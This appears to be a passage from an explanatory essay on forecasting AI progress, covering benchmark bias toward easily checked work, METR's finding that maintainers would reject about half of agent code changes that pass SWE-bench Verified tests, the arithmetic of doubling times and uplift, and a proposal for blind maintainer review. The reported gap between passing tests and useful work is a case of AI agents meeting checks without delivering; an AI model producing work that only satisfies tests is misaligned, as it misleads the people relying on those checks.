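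Easily checked work is overrepresented at every stage, from test design and training to companies' own records, and some work that passes the checks is not useful. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems. Epoch AI's example of work that benchmarks leave out is running five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. METR's assessment of Anthropic has the same gap, because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

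### Why the trend may survive

When growth is exponential, even a large error in the measured level of AI output may shift a forecast only modestly. Suppose a measure overstates AI's output tenfold. True output will reach the overstated level in about 13 months if it doubles every four months, but in almost four years if it doubles every 14 months. The exact conversion rate between AI work and human work therefore matters less when progress is faster, which is a good reason to track the trend even when nobody trusts the measured level.

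The argument is weaker for uplift, because forecasters extrapolate the gain above 1, not the uplift itself. For its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed a coding uplift of 2x, which is a gain of 1. METR's data gave an uplift of 1.04–1.2x, a gain of 0.04 to 0.2, and Anthropic's survey gave 4x, a gain of 3. Compared with starting from a gain of 1, starting from 3 brings any later milestone forward by 1.6 doublings, while starting from 0.2 delays it by 2.3 and starting from 0.04 delays it by more than four. A seemingly small disagreement about present uplift can therefore shift a forecast more than a tenfold error in a measure of output.

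The trend also has to measure the same thing throughout. Suppose agents pass the tests on eight times as many tasks as a year ago, a doubling every four months. If the share of passing work that maintainers would accept has stayed the same, useful output has also grown eightfold. If that share has fallen from half to a quarter, useful output has grown only fourfold, doubling every six months.

Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon rose more slowly than the benchmark trend, which suggests that such a drift is possible. Researchers could check for it by having the same kind of maintainers judge a sample of work from each new generation of models, without telling them which model produced it. If the acceptance rate stayed stable, researchers could use the cheap automatic tests to follow the trend. If it fell, they could use the decline to work out how much to subtract from the trend.
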